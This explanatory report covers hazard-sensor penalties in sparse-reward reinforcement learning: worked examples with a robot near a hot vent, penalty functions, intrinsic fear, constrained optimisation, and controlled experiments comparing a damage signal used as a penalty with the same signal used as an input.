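# Hazard-sensor penalties in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: when they help an agent avoid new dangers and when they distort what it learns

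## What is a hazard-sensor penalty, and why add one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A hazard-sensor penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from that reward in proportion to a sensor reading that tends to rise near something harmful. The sensor might be a thermometer, depth camera, range finder or force sensor. The designer hopes the agent will use the readings to learn to avoid danger before a fire or a fall destroys it.

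### Basic concepts

At each time step *t*, the agent is in a state sₜ (for a robot, perhaps its position and battery charge) and takes an action aₜ, such as moving to a neighboring grid cell. The environment then returns a numerical reward rₜ and a new state sₜ₊₁. The agent chooses actions using its policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing π to collect more reward over the long run.

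Later reward counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks it by the same proportion at every step, so that the quantity the agent tries to maximize, its return, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 on the fourth step is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86, at the start. The task return is the discounted sum of the task's own rewards, without any added penalty or bonus. Calculating it separately lets a designer see how much a penalty lowers it.

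The value V(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. It starts out ignorant of these values and has to estimate them. A large family of methods does so by way of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value it estimates one step later:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

When a step turns out better than predicted, δ is positive and the agent raises its estimate for the state it just left. It lowers the estimate if the step turns out worse, which makes δ negative. Many algorithms also use δ to make the action just taken more or less likely, and a step with zero δ changes neither the estimate nor that likelihood. Because each estimate depends on the next state's estimate, the effect of a reward spreads backward over repeated visits, toward the decisions that led to it.

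### A robot and a hot vent

This report uses one example throughout, small enough to work by hand. A robot can take either of two routes to a goal worth 1, with discount factor γ = 0.95. The short route takes 4 steps. Its second step enters a cell beside a hot vent, where the heat destroys the robot with probability 0.1. The heat sensor reads 1 on that step whether or not the robot survives. The long route takes 8 steps and is safe but faintly warm. The start is cool, and a robot that stays there earns nothing.

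| Choice | Steps to goal | Heat reading | Chance of destruction | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 1 on step 2, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.95³ = 0.772 |
| Long route | 8 | 0.1 on steps 2 to 6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.95⁷ = 0.698 |
| Staying at the start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task reward alone therefore favors the vent route. A destroyed robot loses only the reward for the goal it would otherwise have reached, so arriving four steps sooner outweighs a one-in-ten chance of destruction. The long route would be better only if that chance exceeded 1 − 0.95⁴, about 0.185. Anyone who has to pay for the robots will probably disagree, but the reward doesn't account for the expense of losing one.

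### Why a sparse reward teaches little about danger

The robot's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere and arrives only when the task succeeds. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists sparsity among the general pitfalls of reward design because rare or late reward slows learning. When the robot has to avoid danger, sparse reward causes a more serious problem than slow learning.

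A new robot starts with all its value estimates at zero. If it steps beside the vent and the heat destroys it, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 0. If it instead spends the whole episode wandering among harmless cells, its errors are also all zero. The learning rule leaves the value estimates unchanged in both cases, so the robot learns nothing from being destroyed.

The robot can learn from being destroyed only after it has had some successes. Once it has reached the goal by the short route often enough, its estimate for the cell just before the vent settles near 0.9 × 0.95² = 0.812, so destruction on the next step produces an error of −0.812. But the robot has then learned about the vent only as the loss of a reward it had come to predict, and that reward is hard to find. If the robot picks at random among four actions at each step, a particular sequence of four correct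 moves has a 1 in 256 chance of coming up, and a particular sequence of eight has a 1 in 65,536 chance. The robot is therefore likely to discover the short route first, and every trip along that route passes the vent.

The main attraction of a sensor penalty is that the warning is far more common than the harm. Attaching a large negative reward to destruction also helps, because it makes even the first wreck informative. But the agent then learns about the danger only when a robot is destroyed, and the robot survives nine passes in ten. The heat sensor reads 1 on all ten, so penalizing that reading gives the agent a signal on every pass.

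### The shaped reward

Let hₜ be the sensor's reading at step *t*. The designer picks a penalty weight *w* and trains the agent on

r′ₜ = rₜ − w·hₜ

in place of the task reward rₜ. With w = 0.5, the step beside the vent earns −0.5 and each warm step of the long route earns −0.05. The new robot with its blank estimates now gets a nonzero error the first time it goes near the vent, whatever happens to it there.

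A hazard-sensor penalty is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards or penalties to the task reward to guide learning. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this practice to animal training. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. A bare sensor penalty may change it by making a different route the best one, which a designer might want in the vent example.

A designer may add the penalty to speed up the learning of something the task reward would eventually have taught. In that case, a change in the final policy is a defect. Or the designer may add it to correct the task reward, which they think is wrong because it leaves out the robot's value. The penalty is then meant to change the final policy, and *w* should reflect what the robot is worth. These two motives are easy to confuse because the formula is the same in both cases.

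The same form of penalty appears outside conventional robot training. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, models agents that must spend a working life in one body that wears out, including simulated floor-layers with failing knees. Maass scores each life by its total work yield minus *w* times the total of a felt signal of bodily strain. Setting *w* = 0 removes the penalty, so the agent is scored on yield alone.

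### Three uses of one sensor

A designer can penalize the agent based on a hazard sensor's reading, give the reading to the policy as an input, or keep the reading's total under a limit. These uses have different effects but often occur together, and discussions of "heat-aware" or "pain-aware" robots do not always separate them.

A hazard sensor used as an input gives the agent something to react to. *Fire as a Service* (2026), which describes a fire simulator for robotics, gives an example. The experimenters placed a robot, a fire and a goal in a line on a bare plane and gave the robot four virtual thermal-radiation sensors, one at each corner of its body. At around 8 seconds the readings rose and the robot stopped approaching the fire. It then used the readings to steer around the fire and, once past it at about 25 seconds, headed straight for the goal. The robot used the sensors to steer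 in the moment, and there was no penalty for heat.

A penalty instead acts during training, by changing which behavior earns reward, and the finished policy need never receive the sensor reading. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with no temperature input for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, whose joint motors shut down at around 86 °C. They fitted a thermal model to measured motor temperatures, used it to predict where each temperature would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way, and based the penalty on that prediction. Measured temperature changes too slowly to use directly, since 10 extra watts of heating in a motor raise it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, which is longer than a typical training episode. The same 10 watts change the prediction by roughly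 20 degrees, and the prediction responds within a single gait cycle. The penalty applies mainly to the joints predicted to be hottest. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, the robot walked for 174 minutes, until its battery ran down, whereas a baseline policy overheated after 19 minutes.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance differences in conditions, and the longer run even took place in the warmer room. But the penalty may not account for the whole gap, because Ségas and colleagues also removed three other terms that they judged redundant from the baseline's reward. The experiment does show that a robot can learn to run cool without ever sensing heat, although such a policy can't detect when a motor is hot.

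Earlier work on the same problem gave the policy the temperature as an input and also added a penalty. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) fed the motor temperatures to the policy and penalized it when motors heated up too fast near a threshold of 60 °C. Carrying a 3 kg load, their Unitree A1 robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty, while a policy trained without the temperature penalty stopped after about 7. The runs took place outdoors, and the experimenters could not start them at equal motor temperatures. *Olaf* (2025), which describes a robot built as an animated character, shows why the input is useful alongside the penalty. Without a thermal penalty, the motor that tilts the robot's neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the experimenters halted the test to protect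 the motor. With the penalty, the temperature climbed much more slowly. The policy followed its intended movements closely while the motor was cool and less closely as it neared 80 °C, a change it could not have timed without the temperature input.

To tell whether a hazard signal helps as a penalty or as an input, one has to test the two uses separately. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) did this in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, using a simulated two-joint arm that earned a sparse reward for bringing its hand within 10 mm of a target. A damage signal rose as either joint approached its mechanical limit. They trained the arm with the reward alone, and with the signal added as a penalty, as an input, or as both. The arm learned more slowly with the penalty than without it, so a penalty does not always speed up learning.

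The remaining use keeps the sensor reading out of the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend treating harm as a separate cost *c* with its own total, J_c, and choosing the policy with the highest task return among those that satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d, where *d* is a ceiling set by the designer. In the vent example, a ceiling of 0.5 on a trip's summed heat readings would exclude the short route, which totals 1, and leave the long route, which totals exactly 0.5, as the best choice. The designer still has to decide how much heat is tolerable, but no longer has to decide how many goals a unit of heat is worth.

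One signal can serve all these purposes. In Maass's model, felt strain affects the agent's decisions, shapes its memory and lowers its final score. When the floor-layer chooses the day's work, however, strain is treated as a limit, and the agent picks the best-paid mix of work that keeps felt load under 0.38. Maass prefers a limit because it can be based on the mechanical threshold at which tissue begins to fail, whereas someone would have to make up the weight of a penalty.

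### Pain as the biological model

Much of this borrows from animals. In *Pain*, Seymour argues that the main function of pain is to help animals learn. A child who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away, which limits the burn, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding hot stoves afterward. Learning from pain requires working out which action was the mistake when, say, five actions in a row end in pain. This is the credit assignment problem. Temporal-difference learning solves it by passing the prediction of pain back to the earliest reliable warning, and Seymour cites evidence that the brain does something similar. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a later review of computational models, also treats prediction error as central to learning from pain.

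Seymour also distinguishes nociception, the sensing of a noxious stimulus, from pain, the internal signal that drives learning. In reinforcement learning, nociception corresponds to a sensor input and pain to a penalty. Patients with Charcot arthropathy, which Maass takes as the clinical counterpart of the model, lack this signal and keep putting weight on an injured joint they cannot feel. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) cites a fictional example, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which felt almost no bodily pain and so failed to protect themselves from damage.

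According to Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, roboticists mostly used damage signals to trigger preprogrammed reflexes, while the punishments in reinforcement learning were arbitrary numbers with little connection to the robot's body. A sensor penalty joins the two by basing the punishment on a damage signal. It resembles pain only loosely, though. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues point to evidence that the brain handles punishment and reward through partly different pathways, whereas the shaped reward combines them into one number. On one influential account that Seymour discusses, the brain also suppresses pain when a more important goal, such as escape, is at stake, but a fixed penalty weight doesn't adjust in this way.

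## How does a sensor penalty speed up learning to avoid danger?

A sensor penalty can speed up learning because the agent receives it far more often than it suffers harm, and can receive it earlier, while there is still time to turn back. How much this helps depends on the sensor and on how the designer converts its reading into a penalty.

### A signal on every pass

If the designer penalizes only destruction, and each pass beside the vent has a 10% chance of destroying a robot, the chance of *n* passes without a loss is 0.9ⁿ. It takes 29 passes to have at least a 95% chance of losing a robot (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), whereas the heat sensor registers on the first pass.

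Rarer harms take longer to show up. If each exposure causes harm with a small probability *p*, an agent needs about 3/*p* exposures to have a 95% chance of experiencing the harm at least once, or about 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand hazard.

Rare harm is also a noisy signal. A penalty of 5 for destruction averages 0.5 per crossing, the same as the heat penalty with *w* = 0.5. But the destruction penalty is usually 0 and occasionally 5, so its standard deviation per crossing is 1.5. Estimating its average with a standard error of 0.25, which is still half the average, takes 36 crossings, which destroy an average of 3.6 robots. The heat penalty is 0.5 every time, so one crossing is enough to measure it.

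This precision comes from the designer's choice of *w*, because a heat reading of 1 contains no information about how often heat destroys robots. If *w* is wrong, the robot learns to misjudge the danger of heat just as quickly.

### Penalties that arrive before the harm

The size of each correction to a value estimate is a fraction α, called the learning rate, of the temporal-difference error δₜ:

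V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the agent can make this update at once because it uses its estimate for the next state in place of all the rewards still to come. This works badly when only the last step gives a reward, because the estimate for each earlier state can't change until the estimate for the state after it has changed.

A dead-end corridor with a furnace at the far end illustrates the delay. The robot (or its replacement) walks the four steps to the furnace on every trip, and the furnace always destroys it. The learning rate α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and all estimates start at zero. In one version, the only penalty is 1 for being destroyed. In the other, the robot also receives penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the rising heat on the first three steps.

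| Penalty | Trip | 4 steps from harm | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Destruction only | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.75 |
| Destruction only | 3 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.88 |
| Destruction only | 4 | −0.05 | −0.28 | −0.65 | −0.94 |
| Destruction and heat | 1 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Destruction and heat | 2 | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.54 | −0.75 |

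With the destruction penalty alone, the lower estimates spread back one cell per trip, so the estimate for the first cell stays at zero until the fourth robot burns. The heat penalty brings that estimate to the same −0.05 on the first trip. It also lets a robot learn without burning. A robot that turns round after two steps has already lowered its estimates for the first two cells, whereas without the heat penalty it would have learned nothing from the trip.

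In a longer corridor, the first update to reach the entrance is tiny. The first change to a cell *n* steps from the harm has size αⁿγⁿ⁻¹, which is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for ten steps and a learning rate of 0.1. *RUDDER* (2018), which deals with delayed rewards in general, proves that such updates shrink exponentially with the delay, even with eligibility traces, which spread each error over several preceding states at once. The paper concludes that the number of updates needed also grows exponentially, which is too pessimistic for a corridor that the robot walks the same way every time, because later updates are much larger than the first. Still, the entrance of the ten-step corridor needs nearly 100 trips to get halfway to its final value, and each trip destroys a robot.

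*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains the benefit of shaping in terms of the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before the rewards show whether it chose well. The heat penalty shortens this horizon at the corridor's entrance from four steps to one. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) reports tests of this idea on a grid world with random outcomes and on a two-legged walking task, where learning was faster with a shorter reward horizon.

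Littman (2022) also recommends a short horizon and a wide gap in value between the best action and the others, so that the agent can easily tell them apart. In the vent example, the task reward alone makes the short route worth only about 0.07 more than the long one. With *w* = 0.5, the long route is worth about 0.19 more. A robot with noisy estimates will settle on the long route with the penalty sooner than it would settle on the short route without it.

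In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target past two pillars that were missing from its observations. One reward subtracted 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. The other added a penalty for passing over the top of a pillar and a graded penalty for coming within 8 cm of one, which rose with the square of the closeness. Hao trained 30 policies on each reward and checked them for collisions every 15,000 steps. With the graded penalty, the median policy was collision-free from the first check onward. Without it, the median policy took 127,500 steps to become collision-free, and nine of the 30 still had collisions when training ended at 150,000 steps.

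Increasing the penalty for collisions did not have the same effect. The arm passed the pillars at an average distance of 9.6 mm under the plain collision penalty and 47.9 mm under the graded one. When Hao multiplied the plain penalty by 25, the distance was 9.9 mm, and at 50 times it was 17.3 mm. A collision penalty is zero at both 1 mm and 10 cm from a pillar, so it offers no guidance toward a wider path until the arm hits something.

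The speedup of at least eight times probably overstates what a real robot would achieve, because Hao computed the distances from the simulator's exact geometry and a physical sensor would be noisy. The arm also earned reward for any progress toward the target, so the experiment provides little evidence about sparse rewards. The speedup applied only to collisions. At the end of training, the arm with the graded penalty reached its target less often, 93.5% of the time compared with 99.0%.

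### What makes a reading useful

A useful reading has to rise before the harm, early enough for the agent to react. A robot that needs three steps to stop gains little from one step of warning. The vent's heat reading gives no warning, since it comes on the same step as the possible destruction. Penalizing it still helps, but only because most passes do no damage. If the vent destroyed every robot, penalizing the heat reading would add nothing to a penalty on destruction.

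Some sensors respond too slowly to give any lead time, which is why Ségas and colleagues penalized a predicted motor temperature rather than the measured one. Other dangers give no gradual warning, such as the poisonous plants and fast highways mentioned in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have measured lead time for danger scores computed from camera images.

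The sensor reading also has to track real danger. With *w* = 0.5, the penalty for the faint warmth along the vent robot's long route adds up to about 0.21, nearly a third of its task return, although that heat never harmed anything. If a sensor's reading rises near harmless things, penalizing it will teach the agent to avoid them just as efficiently.

Finally, the agent must be able to predict from its observations where the reading will be high. If the vent is hot on a random half of days and the robot has no heat input, the robot will learn an average penalty of 0.25 for the cell beside the vent and treat hot and cool days alike. Hao's arm could avoid pillars it never observed only because they stood in nearly the same place in every episode, so the arm could infer where they were from its own position.

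The agent's observations can leave out the sensor's reading, as they did for Ségas and colleagues' walking robot. In *Vision-Based Mobile Robotics Obstacle Avoidance With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wenzel, Schön and colleagues, 2021), a simulated wheeled robot steered through corridors by camera, and training used a 100-beam laser range finder only to calculate the reward. The reward was highest when the distances on the robot's left and right were equal. The policy received four consecutive grayscale images and had to learn what closeness to a wall looks like.

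The robot learned this fairly well from grayscale images, but it did better with depth images, which show distance directly. Its average reward rose from 1,455 to 1,627 on a simple circuit and from 1,054 to 1,474 in a maze. This is consistent with the range finder's readings being harder to infer from grayscale images, although each condition had only three training runs. Wenzel and colleagues also argue that a dense reward is much easier to learn from than a sparse one because it gives feedback at every step, but they did not train a robot on a sparse reward to check. The argument is reasonable, but it did not hold for Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues' simulated arm.

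### From reading to penalty

The designer has to choose a function that converts a raw sensor reading, such as a temperature in degrees or a distance in meters, into a penalty. The table compares four common shapes for a reading *h* that runs from 0 (no sign of danger) to 1 (the sensor's maximum). The constants are illustrative.

| Function | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.8 | *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
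| Threshold: 1 if *h* ≥ 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear: *h* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Exponential: (e⁵ʰ − 1)/(e⁵ − 1) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + 9*h*)/ln 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1 |

A threshold penalty is simple and applies only inside the danger zone. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes its robot when the laser range finder detects an obstacle closer than a safety limit. But the penalty doesn't vary with distance inside the zone, so an agent already there receives the same penalty whether it moves toward the obstacle or away from it, until it leaves the zone.

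An exponential penalty is small when a hazard is far away and rises steeply as the agent gets close. *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one for a drone, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. A logarithmic penalty instead rises fastest when sensor readings are weak. This gives the agent the most time to react, but it also penalizes the agent heavily for weak readings that may not indicate danger.

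Distance is a crude measure of danger for something that moves. A drone hovering a meter from a wall is safer than one flying at the wall from three meters away. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, therefore based their penalty on time to collision. They merged the images from a quadrotor's depth cameras into a single map of distances in all directions. For each direction in which the quadrotor was moving, they divided the distance by the closing speed, and they took the shortest resulting time *t* to calculate a penalty of

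exp(−β*t*²)

where β sets how sharply the penalty falls off. With β = 1 and *t* in seconds, an obstacle half a second away costs 0.78, one a second away costs 0.37, and one two seconds away costs 0.02. A hovering drone has no closing speed, so it pays nothing however near the wall is.

This kind of penalty can't cover directions outside the sensor's view. Rehberg and Alexis added a separate reward for flying toward observed space. In a real hallway, when the only active camera pointed away from the goal, the quadrotor turned in place to look where it was going before it moved. The same policy, trained only on simple shapes in simulation, also flew through a forest. But Rehberg and Alexis never trained a policy without the collision-time penalty, so we can't tell how much it contributed to these results.

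A robot with several sensors must also combine their readings. In *Self-Generation of Reward by Logarithmic Transformation of Multiple Sensor Evaluations*, Ono, Kurashige and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to generate its own penalties, so that a designer would not have to write new ones for each task. Their method gives each sensor a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 indicates danger. The score depends on how large the reading is relative to a slowly adapting baseline, how predictable it is, and how long the sensor has been silent.

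An earlier version of the method took a weighted average of the dangerous scores. In a grid world with rough ground and high temperature as hazards, this led the robot to choose a patch with both hazards over a patch with only one. Lower scores meant more danger, and the lone hazard scored 0.088 while the pair scored 0.115 and 0.197. Each hazard in the pair was slightly milder than the lone one, so their average was milder too.

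The newer method adds up how far each score falls below 1, and the penalty is the logarithm of one plus that sum, ln(1 + Σ(1 − score)). The scores vary a little between runs because the baselines adapt. The pair of hazards, with scores of 0.155 and 0.214, gives a penalty of ln(1 + 0.845 + 0.786) = 0.967. The lone hazard, with a score of 0.106, gives ln(1 + 0.894) = 0.638. Each additional hazard always increases the penalty, but by less than the one before. With this penalty, the robot took the safer path.

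Ono and colleagues also tried two hand-written rewards, one with a fixed penalty per hazard and one linear in the readings. Both also led the agent to the safer path, and learning settled slightly sooner with them. On this evidence, the logarithm fixes a problem with the averaging method but does not improve on a simple sum. The method may save a designer some work, although it has many constants of its own to set by hand. The experiment used only one map, with invented sensor values.

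### Learned warnings: intrinsic fear

When no sensor measures the danger, an agent can try to learn a warning signal from its own accidents. An early example is intrinsic fear, which dates from 2016. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes its final form.

A deep Q-network (DQN) can forget how to avoid a catastrophe. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action *a* in state *s*, and it usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from that store. The network gradually loses what it learned from them, and the agent drifts back toward the dangerous states until another catastrophe adds new examples. A larger penalty for the catastrophe doesn't help, because the examples that include the penalty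 disappear too.

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state *s* will soon lead to catastrophe. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The fear radius sets how many states count as dangerous. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from each store. Because the danger store is permanent, the model keeps training on old accidents long after the agent has stopped having them.

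An ordinary DQN moves its estimate for each action toward a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Intrinsic fear subtracts the fear model's output for the next state:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ is a penalty weight, and F serves as the sensor reading. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because starting with a large value made training unstable.

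The clearest demonstration is a toy game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. The ordinary DQN learned to stay back, then forgot and kept falling off for as long as it trained. With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. Lipton and colleagues found that training the DQN more often on its past catastrophes, without the fear model, did not help.

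The designer sets the penalty's lead time by choosing the fear radius. In Cart-Pole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a short radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, the fear model's output was nonzero only for the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to save the pole. On the successful runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspected that these intermediate values explained the success, which fits the corridor example, and they settled on a radius of 20.

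They then tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, it raised scores and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, scores rose but the death rate stayed about the same, so the agent apparently got better at scoring points without getting better at staying alive. In Freeway, the reward is sparse because a chicken scores only by fully crossing a busy road. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

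Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce return. Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy with the highest average task reward spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. An agent that maximizes the penalized reward then loses at most λε of average task reward per step. This holds because the original best policy incurs an average fear penalty of at most λε, so the highest penalized score is at least that policy's average task reward minus λε. Removing the penalty from that score can only raise it.

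With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit rises to 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. The bound is also weak when danger lies on the highest-reward path. The vent robot's best route passes the vent about once every four steps, so with a penalty weight of 0.5 the permitted loss is about 0.13 per step, while the route earns only about 0.24 per step if a new robot replaces each destroyed one. A second theorem shows that the loss due to errors in the fear model shrinks as its training data grow. However, the proof involves a factor of 3,200, so the theorem describes a trend but gives little information about any actual experiment.

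The main drawback of intrinsic fear is that the fear model needs catastrophes to learn from, whereas a thermometer works before any robot has burned. Sanchez and colleagues try to avoid this problem by training the fear model on examples the experimenters prepare beforehand. Their model learned from 38 short image sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. It then penalized the agent whenever its recent movements resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.

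They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated walk to a goal in which one kind of wrong turn ends the episode without any penalty. An agent with no fear signal lasted an average of 115 of a possible 150 steps. Agents lasted 129 steps with the threshold at 0.25 and 135 with it at 0.60, but only 108 with it at 0.95.

An older method, which compared single images and had no threshold, cut the average to 61 steps. Its penalty never switched off, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly. The penalty was about 0.49 per step, or about 73 over the full 150 steps, while the goal was worth at most 1.

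The thresholds solved that problem, but hardly any of these agents found the goal. Their average task reward never rose above 0.001, while an earlier method that started from a known optimal policy scored 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues attribute this to the underlying learning algorithm exploring too little. A fear signal can keep an agent alive longer, but when the reward is sparse, the agent still has to find the goal by chance.

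## Do controlled comparisons show faster or safer learning?

The vent and corridor calculations suggest that a sensor penalty should speed up learning. Controlled comparisons test this by training the same kind of agent on the same task with and without the penalty. The results conflict, partly because "better" can mean mastering the task sooner, coming to less harm while learning, or behaving more safely once trained. A penalty can improve one of these while worsening another.

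### A simulated arm with a damage signal

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues trained a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, a simplified model of the arm on NAO, a small humanoid robot. The arm received a sparse reward of 10 for reaching the target. Each joint's damage signal was zero over the middle 80% of its range. The signal jumped to 0.61 at the start of the outer 10% at either end, then rose along a bell-shaped curve to 1 at the mechanical limit. The penalty was 0.1 times the average signal of the two joints, so it was at most 0.1 per step.

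Training lasted 20 passes, each covering 1,000 pairs of starting postures and targets. Results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so the experimenters tuned each condition separately. They used a genetic algorithm, which generates new settings from the best earlier ones, and ran it for 50 generations of 32 candidates. They then trained the four best candidates for each condition from ten random starting points and tested the arms on 1,000 other targets.

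The table compares each use of the signal with the reward alone. "Error" is the hand's final distance from the target, and "exposure" is the damage signal summed over both joints and all steps. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions really performed alike.

| Measure | Signal as penalty | Signal as input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
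| Error after training | 7% lower (p = 0.96) | 31% lower (p = 0.15) | 9% lower (p = 0.93) |
| Error summed over training | 44% higher (p < 0.001) | 1% lower (p = 0.996) | 19% higher (p = 0.03) |
| Exposure after training | 23% higher (p = 0.44) | 22% lower (p = 0.49) | 18% higher (p = 0.64) |
| Exposure summed over training | 50% higher (p < 0.001) | 3% lower (p = 0.90) | 27% higher (p < 0.001) |

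The penalty clearly slowed learning. A penalized arm stayed inaccurate for longer, though it finished about as accurate as the others. The 44% refers to the area under the error curve, so it doesn't mean the arm needed 44% more training. The penalized arm also spent more of its training near its joint limits, even though a damage penalty is meant to keep it away from them.

The experiment supports using the signal as an input rather than as a penalty, but it gives much less support for adding the input to an arm that has neither. Compared with the penalty, the input led to 36% less exposure after training (p = 0.02) and much faster learning. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the input can improve both learning and final behavior. Its average error was the lowest, at 27 mm compared with 39 mm for the reward alone, but a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in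 seven.

The damage input also added no new information, because it was a fixed function of the joint angles, which the network already received. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs helped by making similar postures easier for the network to tell apart. A thermometer reading would add information, because a robot can't work out from its posture whether a vent is hot. This experiment may therefore understate the value of a real hazard sensor as an input.

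### Why did the penalty slow the arm down?

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues blame adding reward and punishment into a single number. In their example, a reward of 100 coincides with a punishment of 90. The algorithm receives 10, the same as it would for a reward of 10 with no punishment, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

They connect this with research on people. In one study they cite, reward helped people learn a motor skill, while punishment made them react faster but didn't help them learn. In another, punishing errors did help people learn, but they were learning associations. These findings about people don't establish that an algorithm learns worse when it treats punishment as negative reward.

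The experiment also didn't contain the ambiguity in the example. A step that reached the target earned between 9.9 and 10, and every other step earned between −0.1 and 0, so anyone who saw the total could work out both parts. The total doesn't show which joint was near its limit, but the joint angles do.

The learning algorithm is another possible explanation. The arm used an actor-critic method, in which a critic network estimates the value of each state and an actor network chooses the movements. In most such methods, the actor learns from both positive and negative temporal-difference errors, but the arm's version, CACLA, updates the actor only when the error is positive. The reasoning is that if turning the elbow 5 degrees goes badly, the right turn might be 3 degrees, 8 degrees, or in the opposite direction, so moving away from the bad choice may not lead to a better one.

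Under this rule, a penalty can't directly discourage the movement that incurred it. It only lowers the critic's estimates for postures near the limits. Suppose the critic has learned an estimate of −0.05 for a posture with the elbow at its limit. If the arm happens to swing the elbow out of the danger zone, where the estimate is 0, the error is 0 + γ × 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05. The actor learns to repeat that swing whether or not it brought the hand closer to the target.

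These small errors also affect the actor more than their size suggests. The algorithm divides each positive error by a running measure of typical error size, then rounds up to get the number of updates. With the best penalized settings, that measure started at about 2.1. An error of 10 from reaching the target therefore produced five updates, while an error of 0.05 from leaving the danger zone, 200 times smaller, still produced one. A penalty that was negligible as a share of the reward could therefore still change the actor considerably.

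That would explain the slow learning, but it remains a conjecture. Small positive errors also arise without a penalty, whenever the critic's estimates fluctuate. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test the conjecture directly by training the same arm with an actor that also learns from negative errors.

Their tuning further complicates the comparison because the genetic algorithm scored settings only by the final distance to the target, not by speed or exposure. It selected a maximum penalty of 0.1 rather than 1, and a discount factor of 0.887 for the penalized arm. At that discount factor, delaying the reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by about 1.1, eleven times the largest possible penalty for a step. The arm therefore had little incentive to take a longer path to avoid its joint limits, even after it had learned all it could from the reward.

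The conditions also differed in more than the penalty because they were tuned separately. In the best settings for each, the critic's learning rate was 0.0001 with the reward alone, the lowest value the search allowed, and 0.0276 with the penalty. Separate tuning is fairer than tuning only one condition, but it makes the cause of a difference in speed harder to identify.

The search revealed another drawback of the penalty. The best settings in each condition did about equally well, with average errors of 14 to 16 mm on the 100 targets used for tuning. But across the whole final generation, the average error was 89 mm with the penalty and 63 mm without it. A designer who did less tuning would probably have found the penalty more harmful than these experimenters did.

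### Changing the shape of the penalty

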